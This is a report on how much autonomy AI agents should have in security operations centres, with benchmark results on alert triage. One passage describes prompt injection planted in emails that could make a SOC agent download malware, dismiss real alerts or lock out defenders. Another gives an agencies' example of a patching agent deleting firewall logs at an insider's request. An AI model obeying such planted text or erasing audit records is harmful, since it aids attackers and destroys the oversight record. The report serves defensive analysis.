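# AI agents in security operations centres: how much automation is safe, and what contests between human and AI defenders show

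## What a security operations centre does and where AI agents fit

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Banks, hospitals, universities and government departments run their own or pay an outside firm to do it. The work has always depended on people reading alerts. Since about 2023, researchers and security firms have been giving some of that reading to AI agents, which are language models that choose and use tools over several steps to complete a task. Some agents only report what they find, while others can lock out a user or disconnect a computer from the network. Practitioners disagree about which of these actions should require a person's approval. Some of the evidence on this question comes from contests that give AI systems and human teams the same attacks or puzzles.

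### From alert to recovery

John Hubbard, who writes for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, sums up the work of a security operations centre in five stages: collect data, detect threats in it, triage the resulting alerts, investigate the ones that matter, and respond to real threats.

Software does most of the collecting and detecting. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools run on each laptop and server, record what programs do there, and raise an alert when the behaviour looks like an attack. They can also isolate the machine on command. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects logs from firewalls, servers, cloud services and login systems in one place, converts them to a common format and runs rules across them. It can then raise an alert on a pattern such as fifty failed passwords followed by a successful one. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*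 (Crowley, 2026), 86% of the practitioners asked said endpoint alerts trigger a response from their team, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users.

Analysts usually work in tiers. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, describe a university SOC where researchers worked as entry-level analysts. Students there staff tier 1. They claim alerts from a queue, look up the addresses and accounts involved, write down what they find, and either close the alert or pass it to tier 2. Tier 2 analysts have wider access and know the network better, so they investigate the alerts that tier 1 could not resolve and choose the response. Larger operations add a third tier, which hunts for intruders that alerts have missed, and sometimes a fourth, which sets policy and makes the major decisions during incidents such as a ransomware outbreak.

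The rest of this report refers to four kinds of work. Alert triage means quickly deciding whether an alert is harmless, needs investigation or must go up a tier. Investigation establishes how the intruder got in, which machines and accounts they touched, and whether they are still there. Containment stops the intruder from going further, for example by isolating a computer or disabling an account. Recovery repairs the damage by removing whatever the intruder left behind, restoring systems and giving people their accounts back.

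The pressure to automate comes mainly from triage. Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that nearly half go uninvestigated in many organisations. According to the SANS Institute (2025), the typical SOC has ten full-time staff and runs around the clock. Ten people on 40-hour weeks work about 57 hours a day between them, which leaves little more than a minute for each of 3,000 alerts. The researchers in the university SOC needed about 13 minutes to handle a ticket by hand. The comparison is rough, because these numbers come from different organisations and SIEM rules bundle many alerts together before analysts see them, but it would have to be off by a factor of ten for staff to keep up by hand.

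Many of those alerts are harmless, but estimates of the share vary widely. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites industry reports that put it at 40–45% and academic work that puts it near 99%. Some of that gap may come from differences in what counts as a false alarm. The paper sorts harmless alerts into those caused by a flawed rule, those caused by bad data, and "benign positives", in which the rule correctly flagged suspicious activity that turned out to be expected, such as an administrator's routine work. The total depends heavily on whether benign positives are counted as false alarms.

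### One alert, followed through an agent

Suppose a payroll clerk signs in to her work account from the office in Leeds at 09:05. At 10:20 someone signs in to the same account from São Paulo. A thief may have stolen her password, or she may have switched on a VPN, a service that routes her traffic through another country, to watch a football match.

A SIEM rule raises the alert without using a language model. It compares the new login with earlier ones and writes a record. In the data that Wei and colleagues collected from working SOCs, such a record contains the user name, network address, city, country, internet provider, operating system, browser and a risk score.

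The agent's part starts when the harness passes that record to the model. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, restricts its actions and logs them. It also supplies standing instructions on how this SOC works. The model then decides what kind of problem this is and what to check first. In Wei and colleagues' CORTEX system, one agent makes this decision and routes each alert to one or more of seven prepared workflows, such as "geographic impossibility".

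The model then searches the logs. It picks a search tool and fills in the parameters, in this case the account, the past thirty days and all sign-ins. The harness runs the query against the SIEM and returns the rows. The model has only those rows to work from, so a mistake in the query, such as the wrong time zone, can produce accurate results that don't answer the intended question. Some of the judgement at this step is fixed in advance. In CORTEX, an impossible-travel alert deserves action if the two logins are more than 500 miles apart and the time between them is too short for the journey. The logins from Leeds and São Paulo easily meet that test, but this proves little if the clerk has a VPN, which can make a login appear to come from another country.

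The agent then checks threat intelligence, meaning databases of addresses, domains and files that others have linked to attackers. Software does the lookup, and the model judges how much weight to give the result. Banstola and colleagues print a real trace of their agent investigating a university computer that had contacted a suspicious outside server. VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many scanning engines, returned detections from 17 of 95 engines for the domain and from none of 95 for the numerical address behind it. The agent wrote that the domain was a "confirmed" control server for malware. The model chose the word "confirmed" itself, though an analyst might well have reached the same view, since the original alert had also matched a known signature.

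The most useful evidence about the clerk's login is probably her own history. The agent can use the staff directory and device inventory to check whether the São Paulo login came from her usual laptop, whether it passed the second login check on her phone, and whether she has used that VPN provider before. The software returns each fact separately, so the model has to put them together and notice if one is missing.

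None of this has to happen in a set order. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state, selects an action, executes it, and reasons over the result to choose the next step. In the university case, the firewall log gave only an outside address. The agent used a second log to find the internal address behind it, a third to match that address to a device, and the staff directory to find the owner, with each query depending on the previous answer.

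The model gives a verdict when it has enough evidence or reaches the harness's step limit. Here too, designers can apply a fixed rule to the model's opinion. CORTEX treats an alert as actionable if any one of its workflows classifies it that way, which errs towards alerting people. Otherwise, the alert goes into one of the harmless categories above or, if there is too little evidence, is marked "undetermined". The model then writes a report in a fixed format with the verdict, the reasons, the addresses and accounts involved, and suggested next steps. The harness logs every tool call, so a reviewer can check the report against the log.

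The last step is to act on the verdict, which for the clerk might mean ending her open sessions, disabling the account and forcing a new password. The model can recommend these actions in any system, but it can carry out only those its tools allow. The agent in the university SOC recommended isolating the suspect computer, but every tool that Banstola and colleagues list is for looking up information, and an analyst reviewed the report. If the same model also had a tool for disabling accounts, and permission to use it, it could lock a user out on the same verdict.

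### What came before: playbooks and chat assistants

Automatic containment is older than language models. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run playbooks, which are scripts of if-then rules. A playbook for the clerk's case might disable the account and open a ticket if the country is new for this user and the second login check failed. It would act within seconds and in the same way every time, and anyone could read the script beforehand. But it would also lock out a sales director who had just landed in Brazil and failed the second check because her phone battery was flat, unless the script included an exception for such cases.

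The author of a playbook decides in advance which facts matter and which steps follow, whereas an agent decides while it works. An agent can therefore handle cases that nobody foresaw, but nobody has reviewed its steps beforehand, and they may vary from one run to the next. The two also combine well, because an agent can investigate and then respond by starting a playbook whose effects people know.

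Chat assistants are the other kind of tool similar to AI agents. An analyst can paste the clerk's alert into one and get a sensible explanation of impossible travel and a list of things to check, but she has to do the checking herself. Security vendors have built such assistants into many existing products, where they turn plain-language questions into log queries or suggest a next step. Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026) distinguishes the two by scope, with an assistant working inside one product and an agent working across all of them. Dropzone AI sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this distinction. But it also quotes Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, as observing that many features sold as "AI agents" are really assistants, which is important when reading the adoption figures below.

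### A ladder of autonomy

An autonomy level describes how much an AI system may do before a person must approve or can intervene. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels for SOCs, adapted from the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. Each level covers a range of values of A, a number that runs from 0 (fully manual) to 1 (fully autonomous). The table applies their levels to the payroll clerk.

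| Level | A | What happens after the São Paulo login | If the analyst does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | about 0 | An analyst searches the logs, looks up the address and disables the account by hand | The account stays open |
| 1, decision support | 0.2–0.4 | Software scores the alert as severe and suggests a password reset; the analyst decides and carries it out | The account stays open |
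| 2, action with approval | 0.4–0.6 | The agent investigates, prepares the lock and waits for a click | The account stays open |
| 3, action under supervision | 0.7–0.8 | The agent locks the account, and calls for an analyst only if the case is unclear | The account stays locked |
| 4, full autonomy | 0.9–1.0 | The agent locks the account, cleans up, restores access and files the report; people audit its decisions later | The agent finishes the job |

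The last column shows the most important distinction. At Level 2 nothing happens until a person approves, whereas at Level 3 a person can watch and override, but the action stands if they do nothing. People often call Level 2 "human in the loop" and Level 3 "human on the loop", but the labels are easily confused. Mohsin and colleagues head their Level 3 "human-in-the-loop", then describe supervision "on the loop" in the text beneath, and elsewhere they put Level 2 under "on the loop" as well. Asking what happens if the analyst doesn't respond is a more reliable way to tell the levels apart.

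They also offer a formula for how much autonomy a task should get:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. If both weights are one half and the clerk's case has complexity 0.4, risk 0.6 and trust 0.5, A is 0.75, which is Level 3. If the account belongs to a system administrator, complexity might be 0.6 and risk 1.0. A then falls to 0.6, the top of Level 2, and the agent has to ask for confirmation. This matches one of the paper's examples, in which the software waits for confirmation before it isolates a critical server or a privileged account.

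The equation is a reasonable guide to whether each factor raises or lowers A, but it would be a mistake to rely on it for more than that. When trust (T) is 1, the second term is zero and A is 1 whatever the risk, so a fully trusted agent could do anything to any system. Trust is itself a weighted sum of how explainable the system is, how well it has performed and how certain it is, and someone has to assign a number to each.

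A single agent can also have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. It might close obvious false alarms on its own but need approval to disable an account. Closing alerts without review is risky too, because if an alert was real, nobody is then looking for the intruder.

### The measures

An agent can make two kinds of error when it judges an alert. A false positive is a harmless event flagged as an attack, and a false negative is a real attack judged harmless. Recall is the share of real attacks that the agent flags, and precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks.

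If 20 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks, and an agent flags 50 alerts including 18 of the real ones, its recall is 90% (18 of 20) and its precision is 36% (18 of 50). It has made 32 false positives and 2 false negatives, so it has judged 96.6% of the alerts correctly. An agent that closed every alert unread would score 98%, so an accuracy figure means little without the share of alerts that are real attacks. The term "false positive" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a detection rule raising a pointless alert or to the agent failing to dismiss that alert.

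Mean time to respond is the average time from an alert to the response, but teams differ on when to start and stop measuring. Crowley recommends measuring from detection to containment, though the figure SOCs most often report, at 70%, is the number of incidents they handled. Mean time to respond also excludes attacks that nobody detects. Mohsin and colleagues cite a 2024 IBM report in which organisations took an average of 204 days to identify a breach and 73 more to contain it, so a SOC can respond to its alerts in minutes while an undetected intruder remains in its network for months.

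Little evidence has been published on how much time agents save in triage. CORTEX took a median of about two and a half minutes per alert. Banstola and colleagues had researchers triage eight real tickets both by hand and with their agent, and report a time saving of about 40%. Their table gives totals of 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, which is nearer 36%. Most of the saving comes from the four tickets that the researchers had already worked through by hand before using the agent. On the other four, where the agent went first, the two methods took almost the same time. Familiarity with a ticket helps whichever method goes second, and eight tickets are too few to separate that effect from the agent's. There is more data on how often agents reach the right verdict.

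### How widely SOCs use agents

Almost everyone in the field now uses some AI, but far fewer use agents in the sense above. The figures in circulation combine the two groups.

In Crowley's survey of 444 respondents, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them a defined part of how the SOC works. The other 43% used them informally. The question covered every kind of AI, including the machine-learning detectors that SOCs had long before chatbots. The SOC-CMM 2026 report, another study of SOC practice, looked at agents specifically and found that their use had grown 118% in a year, according to The Hacker News (2026). No starting level is given, so this could mean a rise from 5% of SOCs to 11% or from 30% to 65%. In the same report, 10% of SOCs rated the value they got from AI as excellent, about 19% as good, and 71% as some or none.

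Gartner's figures for the adoption of AI agents in security operations differ by a factor of ten or so. In its 2025 survey, quoted in MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025*, 42% of security leaders said their organisations were piloting or using AI agents for threat detection and response. In June 2026, according to Dropzone AI, Gartner analysts put the market penetration of AI SOC agents at 1% to 5%, and that of built-in assistants at 20% to 50%. The survey counted pilots, which the 2026 estimate probably did not, and many of the leaders surveyed may have had assistants marketed as agents. Growth cannot explain the gap, because the later figure is lower. The lower estimate seems closer to the truth for agents that investigate across several tools, although it may miss those that SOCs have built for themselves.

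Vendors' material needs more caution. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports generative AI in 77% of security stacks, but says some respondents may have misidentified which type of AI they had. Microsoft tells customers that agents automate "the noise of triage" and free analysts to investigate complex attacks and hunt for new ones. That may turn out to be right, but it is a sales claim about what the product is meant to do.

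Gartner's *Innovation Insight: AI SOC Agents* (2025), republished by the security vendor Sangfor, gives the fullest list of the steps agents take on: triage, help with investigations, incident summaries, ideas for threat hunting, new detection rules and advice on containment. Only some products also carry out the containment. The report adds that the agents are "not a replacement for human operators" and that their claimed benefits are mostly unproven. Crowley's survey does not report the share of SOCs that let an agent disable an account without human approval, the figure that would best show how much autonomy agents have.

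## Three views on how much to automate

Few people in the field object to an agent that searches logs or looks up an address. The disagreement is over who should decide what to do once the agent has judged an alert, such as whether to lock a payroll clerk's account. One camp argues that a defence which waits for a person will lose to faster attackers. Another wants AI to investigate but people to decide. Several national cyber agencies would set the level of automation according to the action, giving agents more freedom where a mistake would do little damage.

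### Waiting for a person takes too long

Joe Slowik argued for speed at the Infosecurity Europe conference in June 2026. He is director of cybersecurity alerting strategy at Dataminr, a company that sells AI-generated alerts about emerging threats. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity Teams Which Don’t Leverage AI are “Doomed to Fail”*, quotes him as saying that processes driven by a human in the loop "just don't adapt to new adversary timescales". Slowik used to be sceptical of machine learning, but he now thinks it is impractical for an analyst to investigate and summarise an intrusion by hand, because attackers can start exploiting a new vulnerability within days or even hours.

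Slowik's example was React2Shell, a vulnerability in the React web software that attackers exploited within hours. A SOC that relied only on people might have needed days to report on how to respond. Slowik wants agents to collect what is known about a vulnerability, work out which parts of the network are most open to attack, and find the best way to protect them. The SOC could then act before the attackers had finished, "instead of waiting until after the ransom notice".

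The same reasoning applies to the approval itself. Suppose the thief in São Paulo needs twenty minutes to change the bank details on the payroll, and the analyst on call takes thirty minutes to open the agent's request to lock the account. At Level 2 of the autonomy ladder, the agent can't lock the account until she approves, so however good her judgement, her approval arrives ten minutes after the thief has redirected the money. To act in time, the SOC would have to decide beforehand which actions the agent may take without approval. SOCs already do this with playbooks, and an agent would extend the practice to cases nobody had written a rule for.

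The premise that attacks are speeding up has some official support. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts speed and scale first among the features that distinguish AI-enabled attacks. Both make it harder to take countermeasures within the usual timelines.

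Slowik would keep human approval. He told the conference that humans will "still definitely be making decisions", with AI helping them to keep up. According to Palmer, Slowik wants to automate the investigation and the resulting report.

Outright support for action without people is hard to find, and the clearest example comes from Gartner, a firm better known for arguing the opposite. In a September 2025 announcement, Gartner (2025) predicted that the number of documented software vulnerabilities would pass one million by 2030, up from about 277,000, and promoted the idea of an "Autonomous Cyber Immune System". It wrote that organisations will need countermeasures that act "preemptively and independently of humans to neutralise potential attackers before they strike". The announcement is addressed to product and innovation leaders, who decide what technology companies build. It concerns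 defences that work before an attack, whereas containment in a SOC deals with an intruder who is already inside, so someone who accepts Gartner's argument could still want a person to approve containment.

Companies that sell SOC software use bolder language. Splunk's main product is a SIEM, and a post on its website, Mitra's *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, says the autonomous SOC "is real". Mitra cites research by the analyst firm Omdia, which found that 56% of organisations believed they could have a fully autonomous SOC within three years and 65% already used agentic AI in security operations. The 56% figure reflects organisations' expectations of themselves, which may be optimistic. Mitra also says the future isn't about replacing analysts.

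MSP Channel's *AI and the rise of the autonomous SOC*, a trade magazine article, argues that the cost of AI rises with the number of alerts, which could make it too expensive to use on all of them today. The article forecasts that costs will fall as the technology matures, and that the autonomous SOC will go through a period of disappointment before it becomes an established form of defence.

A SOC described as "autonomous" is often less automated than the word suggests. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI*, which advertises Google's own triage agent, describes an autonomous SOC as one where agents gather evidence, analyse it and deliver a verdict, while a person oversees them and makes the final decisions. This is Level 2 on the ladder in the previous section. Google and Slowik would therefore disagree about little in practice, although Google calls the arrangement autonomous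 and Slowik says humans will continue to make decisions.

### AI investigates and people decide

Gartner published the note *Predict 2025: There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC* on 18 December 2024, according to *Gartner© Report*, a page where the network provider Riedel Networks offers the note to potential customers. Pete Shoard, a Gartner vice-president and analyst, explained the reasoning three months later in The Nation's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025).

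Shoard argues mainly that complete automation "would require flawless accuracy, which is unobtainable". He adds that by the time a team has automated one thing, ten new problems have come up. He recommends automating particular tasks, such as adding context to an alert, but leaving the investigator's role as a whole to a person. He also expects this to save money. Gartner forecast that a quarter of common SOC tasks would become 50% more cost-efficient by 2027.

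He also thinks people have an advantage in organisational knowledge, office dynamics and intuition. In the clerk's case, an analyst in Leeds might know that the salary run closes at eleven and that only this clerk can release it, so she would probably ring the clerk before locking anything. The agent would know about the deadline only if someone had recorded it in a system the agent can search. But Gartner's Eric Ahlm and Jeremy D'Hoinne suggest in *Innovation Insight*, the October 2025 note on AI SOC agents, that agents which learn from their supervisors could retain operational knowledge after those people leave.

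Responsibility is another reason to keep the decision with a person. Gupta, in *AI in the SOC*, argues that the most critical stages of an investigation rely on "human judgement, context and accountability". He runs the British and Irish business of Cognizant, which sells IT and security services, including human-led operations, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. If a SOC cuts off a hospital's prescription system on a false alarm, the hospital will want to know who made the decision and why. An analyst who made it can answer for it. If an agent made it, responsibility falls on whoever set the agent's permissions, perhaps months earlier and without considering the prescription system.

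Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thinks attackers' methods are too complex and unpredictable for a machine ever to protect fully against them, according to ITPro's *Forrester*. Forrester's *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream* contrasts security with chess, where computers have beaten the best human players since 1997. Chess players follow a finite set of rules, and machine learning does well under such constraints. Attackers prefer to break rules, especially those that defensive technology depends on. An autonomous SOC could work only within the limits its designers had set, and attackers would look for methods outside those limits.

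Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud who once worked at Gartner, reaches a similar conclusion. He told Cybersecurity Dive that he couldn't imagine AI soon managing strategic risk analysis, crisis communications or the hunt for top-tier state hackers. Fighting such groups "is a human task", he said, because "as of today, humans still outsmart machines". Unlike Mellen's claim about what technology can ever do, Chuvakin's is about what it can do now, so he would have to revise it if models improved enough.

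Much of this criticism is aimed at a SOC with no people in it. In *A Brief Guide for Dealing with ‘Humanless SOC’ Idiots*, which he describes as a rant, Chuvakin calls those who expect one "delusional". But a SOC could employ fifty analysts and still let an agent lock accounts without their approval. Even if people will always have work to do in a SOC, that doesn't settle whether they must approve each lock. The arguments from local knowledge and responsibility seem more useful for that question because they apply to individual decisions.

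Supporters of the division of labour acknowledge that it also has a drawback, because analysts learn to judge investigations by doing them. Shoard predicted that 75% of SOC teams would see their basic analysis skills erode by 2030 as automation spread, and he warned Cybersecurity Dive about "underdeveloped staff" who depend too much on AI. Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028* describes how automation reduces junior roles while making SOCs rely more on senior analysts. Those senior analysts learned the job in junior roles. If AI does all the investigating for ten years, the people making the decisions may be worse at spotting a bad investigation than their predecessors.

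### Gartner's current position

Gartner's recent publications assume that people will still work in SOCs, and mostly discuss what those people will do. In February, Gartner (2026) named AI-driven SOC tools as one of the year's main cybersecurity trends. It said the tools improve triage and investigation but also bring staffing pressure, more training and changing costs. Its analyst Alex Michaels advised security leaders to "prioritize people as much as technology" and to adopt human-in-the-loop frameworks, but his advice does not specify which actions should need approval. Gartner's *Top Cybersecurity Trends CISOs Must Act on in 2026* adds that every analyst will need new training to use AI SOC agents, and that leaders who neglect skills will be less able to examine their tools' findings critically.

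A later Gartner note describes larger changes to SOC jobs. According to Strike48's *The Roles Required for the AI-Enabled SOC*, a vendor's page that offers the note to readers, the work of the first-tier triage analyst is being absorbed into "AI-supervised case validation". Gartner expects security operations teams to have 50% more engineers than analysts by 2028. Gartner's *Staffing the SOC in 2030* (2026), a session that Shoard was due to give in London in September, was about where SOCs should invest in people as agents spread. Gartner therefore still expects people to work in the SOC of 2030, though fewer of them will spend their days reading alerts.

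Gartner sells research and advice, not SOC tools, and vendors such as Strike48 and Riedel Networks use its notes to attract customers. In the October 2025 note, Ahlm and D'Hoinne observed that some vendors aim to automate whole workflows while others build tools to assist existing staff. They recommended one-year subscriptions and told buyers not to tie an agent project to staff cuts, which is advice that vendors may not welcome. They also thought it unclear how much work supervising the agents takes, which could reduce any time saved.

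### Autonomy that depends on the action

The argument for varying autonomy by action is that an agent will probably be wrong sometimes, and the damage depends heavily on the tools it has. It might run a bad query about the clerk, invent a fact or fall for an attacker's trick. If it can only read logs, the result is a mistaken report. If it can end her sessions, she has to sign in again, and if it can wipe her laptop, she may lose a week's work. The harness can restrict the agent's tools even when the model's judgement has failed. A SOC can then let agents act quickly where mistakes do little harm and keep people for the decisions where they could do serious harm.

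The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom take this approach. None of them sells the products concerned. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), is written for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. CISA (2026), one of the two American partners, announced it on 1 May. The guidance covers agents of every kind, so a SOC has to work out for itself how the advice applies.

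One of its examples shows why the agencies emphasise permissions. An organisation gives an agent the job of installing security patches, with broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch on every device and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's permissions allow both, so it does both and deletes the record of the insider's activity. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion without any improvement in the model.

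The agencies ask organisations to classify each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match. System designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval. The table applies the main requests to a SOC.

| Kind of action | Example in a SOC | What the agencies ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up information | Searching a month of the clerk's sign-ins | Only the access the task needs, with a log of every tool the agent uses |
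| Moderate stakes | Ending the clerk's open sessions | Agreement among several agents, and a way to undo the action |
| High stakes or hard to reverse | Resetting a hospital's records server | Human approval beforehand, as well as agreement among agents |
| Deleting logs or audit records | Clearing old firewall logs | Hold the request until a person has reviewed and approved it |
| Unclear case | Conflicting evidence about the São Paulo login | Stop and pass the case to a person |

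Sorting actions this way takes some care, because the same command can belong in different rows depending on the machine. Isolating the clerk's laptop inconveniences one person, while isolating the server that runs prescriptions could harm patients. Undoing an action also doesn't always undo its effects. An administrator can unlock the clerk's account in a minute, but if the salary deadline passed while it was locked, several hundred people may be paid late.

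Some of the agencies' other requests would change how a SOC builds its agents. They suggest separating "Reader" and "Actuator" roles, so that the agent that reads suspicious emails cannot lock accounts. They want agents to receive credentials for high-impact actions only when needed, and to have no power to alter logs. They also advise organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent. If one faulty detection rule produces 300 pointless alerts a day, rewriting the rule may be safer than using an agent to dismiss them.

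The agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks, giving the agent more independence in stages as evaluations justify it, and reducing that independence after failures. An agent might spend its first months only recommending account locks, then lock ordinary staff accounts itself, but need approval for administrators' accounts for much longer. The formula from Mohsin and colleagues also allows more autonomy as trust grows.

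It is less clear how much the guidance would allow a SOC to automate today. The agencies say organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give it broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Sign-in records for a whole workforce are arguably sensitive, and a tool that can disable any account is arguably critical. On a strict reading, the guidance might rule out even the lookups in the top row of the table in many SOCs. But the agencies also describe how to control high-stakes actions with human approval, which would be pointless if agents could have no part in those actions. The more natural reading is that an agent may prepare a high-stakes action but not carry it out by itself. Letting agents read any log freely would be more permissive than anything the agencies recommend.

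NIST is less prescriptive. The December 2025 draft by Megas and colleagues applies its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and one of the draft's three areas is the use of AI for defence. In that area, the draft describes AI that sifts alerts, ranks threats and suggests what to do during an attack. Some teams, it notes, are experimenting with groups of agents that act against attacks while checking one another's work. The draft also lists automated lock-down among the opportunities. Its overview of AI-enabled defence contains no rule about when a person must approve a lock-down, and leaves organisations to evaluate continuously whether the technology is mature enough for their needs.

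Human control does come up elsewhere in NIST's work. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile presentation* lists "human-in-the-loop" among the themes of the first workshop behind the draft. Farmer and Abutouq, in *Cybersecurity Insight*, a summary for clients of the law firm Wilson Elser, read the draft as emphasising human oversight of actions that AI takes or assists, and they advise adding human-in-the-loop controls to AI-assisted tools. The draft was still not final in June 2026. The comment period had closed, and NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

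### Four disputed questions

In the clerk's case, Slowik, Shoard and the agencies could probably agree that a suitably restricted agent can be allowed to gather the evidence. Whether the agent should lock her account without asking depends on four factual questions.

One question is how accurately agents judge alerts. Shoard rules out full automation because agents will never be perfectly accurate, but human analysts also make mistakes, and playbooks lock accounts using rules known to be crude. A supporter of faster automation would therefore compare the agent's error rate with the analyst's. The type of error also matters, since missing a real attack causes different problems from locking out innocent staff.

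People also disagree about the value of human checking. Requiring approval makes sense if the analyst notices when the agent is wrong. If she approves nearly everything because the reports are well written and the queue is long, the approval step slows the SOC down without protecting it. Shoard's prediction about eroding skills implies that checking could get worse over the years even if it works well now.

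Attackers may also try to deceive a SOC agent, which has to read material they wrote, including emails, file names and web addresses. Some of this material may contain prompt injection, text planted so that the agent takes it as an instruction. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An attacker might also try to make an agent dismiss a real alert or lock out the people who could stop the attack. If such tricks are easy, an agent that is accurate on ordinary alerts could still be unsafe to trust with containment.

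Last, people disagree about how to weigh the risks of delay against the risks of acting by mistake. The agencies' advice to stop and escalate when a case is unclear works well for an agent that approves purchases, because a late purchase usually does little harm. In a SOC, a real intruder can keep working while the case waits for an analyst. A SOC therefore has to estimate how much harm an hour's delay would do if the attack is real, and how much harm a mistaken lock would do if it isn't. Both estimates will differ between a clerk's account and a hospital server.

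## How accurately AI agents judge alerts

An agent can judge 98% of alerts correctly even though nine in ten of the alerts it escalates are harmless. If a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and 20 come from real attacks, an agent with 95% recall catches 19 attacks and misses one. If it also wrongly escalates 2% of the harmless alerts, or about 200, analysts receive about 219 alerts, of which 19 are attacks, so precision is just under 9%. The agent has still judged about 9,800 of the 10,000 alerts correctly, and its developer could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy. A script that closed every alert unread would be 99.8% accurate and miss all 20 attacks.

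The agent in this example is still useful. A ten-person team could never read all 10,000 alerts in a day, but it can just about manage 219, which take about 47 hours at the 13 minutes per ticket that Banstola and colleagues measured in their university SOC. False escalations do much more harm if the agent can act on its verdicts. Each one wastes 13 minutes of an analyst's time when the agent only writes reports, but an agent that locks accounts at Level 3 could lock out some 200 innocent people a day.

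Precision is low here because attacks are rare. If half the alerts were attacks, an agent with the same error rates would have a precision of about 98%. A test with many attacks can therefore make an agent look much more precise than it would be in a SOC.

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested AI agents on their benchmark, SIABench, which includes 100 network alerts, half of them attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 98 correctly, missing two attacks and escalating none of the harmless alerts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96 correctly, catching every attack but escalating four of the 50 harmless alerts. Claude's score was only two points lower, but at its false escalation rate of 8%, a SOC that receives 10,000 harmless alerts a day would get about 800 false escalations.

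GPT-5's performance there is harder to predict. On 35 further alerts, it missed one of the five attacks but again escalated none of the harmless ones, bringing its total to 80 harmless alerts without a mistake. An agent that wrongly escalates 2% of harmless alerts would get the same result about one time in five, so 80 alerts are too few to show whether GPT-5 is better than the agent in the example.

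### A test where agents must find the evidence

SIABench supplies a recording of the network traffic with each alert, but analysts in a SOC usually have to find the evidence themselves. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that also tests how well agents find evidence.

The alerts come from replaying four days of logs from a public dataset through the rules of Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. In the logs, attackers scan a network, probe its WordPress site for weaknesses and gain administrator rights on a machine. An agent starts with one alert and chooses its own searches. It can fetch related alerts, look up an account or address, count alerts by type and look for unusual patterns. It then escalates or dismisses the alert, and the test software compares its decision with a hidden label based on the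 dataset's record of the attack.

The main test used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. Tsegai and colleagues compared five common agent designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and then tested a sixth design of their own, called AIDA. The table gives the results, with some counts taken from the paper and the rest calculated from its published rates. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), so a system needs high precision and high recall to score well.

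| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attacks missed (of 225) | False escalations (of 1,022) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 | 1 | 0.744 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 | 15 | 0.625 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 | 3 | 0.622 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 | 65 | 0.550 |
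| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 | 69 | 0.371 |
| AIDA | One agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides | 7 | 12 | 0.958 |

All five common agent designs missed at least 40% of the attacks. The simplest did best, and more computation didn't help. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and scored lowest.

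The transcripts suggest some reasons for the missed attacks. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but 30.3% when at least one did. The other designs showed the same pattern, and about a third of all missed attacks came from investigations that found no records. A search in the wrong time zone could cause such a mistake. Some attacks may also leave few traces, which would make the searches return nothing and the alert harder to judge. Even so, an empty result is evidence that an alert is harmless only if the search would have found an attack had there been one, and none of the five designs had a step for checking that.

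Asking an agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Using a self-checking method called Self-Refine, the agent changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 mistakes but making 79 correct verdicts wrong. Using another, Chain-of-Verification, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In most of the Self-Refine changes, the agent had found no new evidence and was only reinterpreting what it had already read.

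The agents also did not consistently work harder before dismissing an alert, even though nobody may look at a dismissed alert again. Four of the five designs found fewer records on average before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

### AIDA and its 96.9% recall

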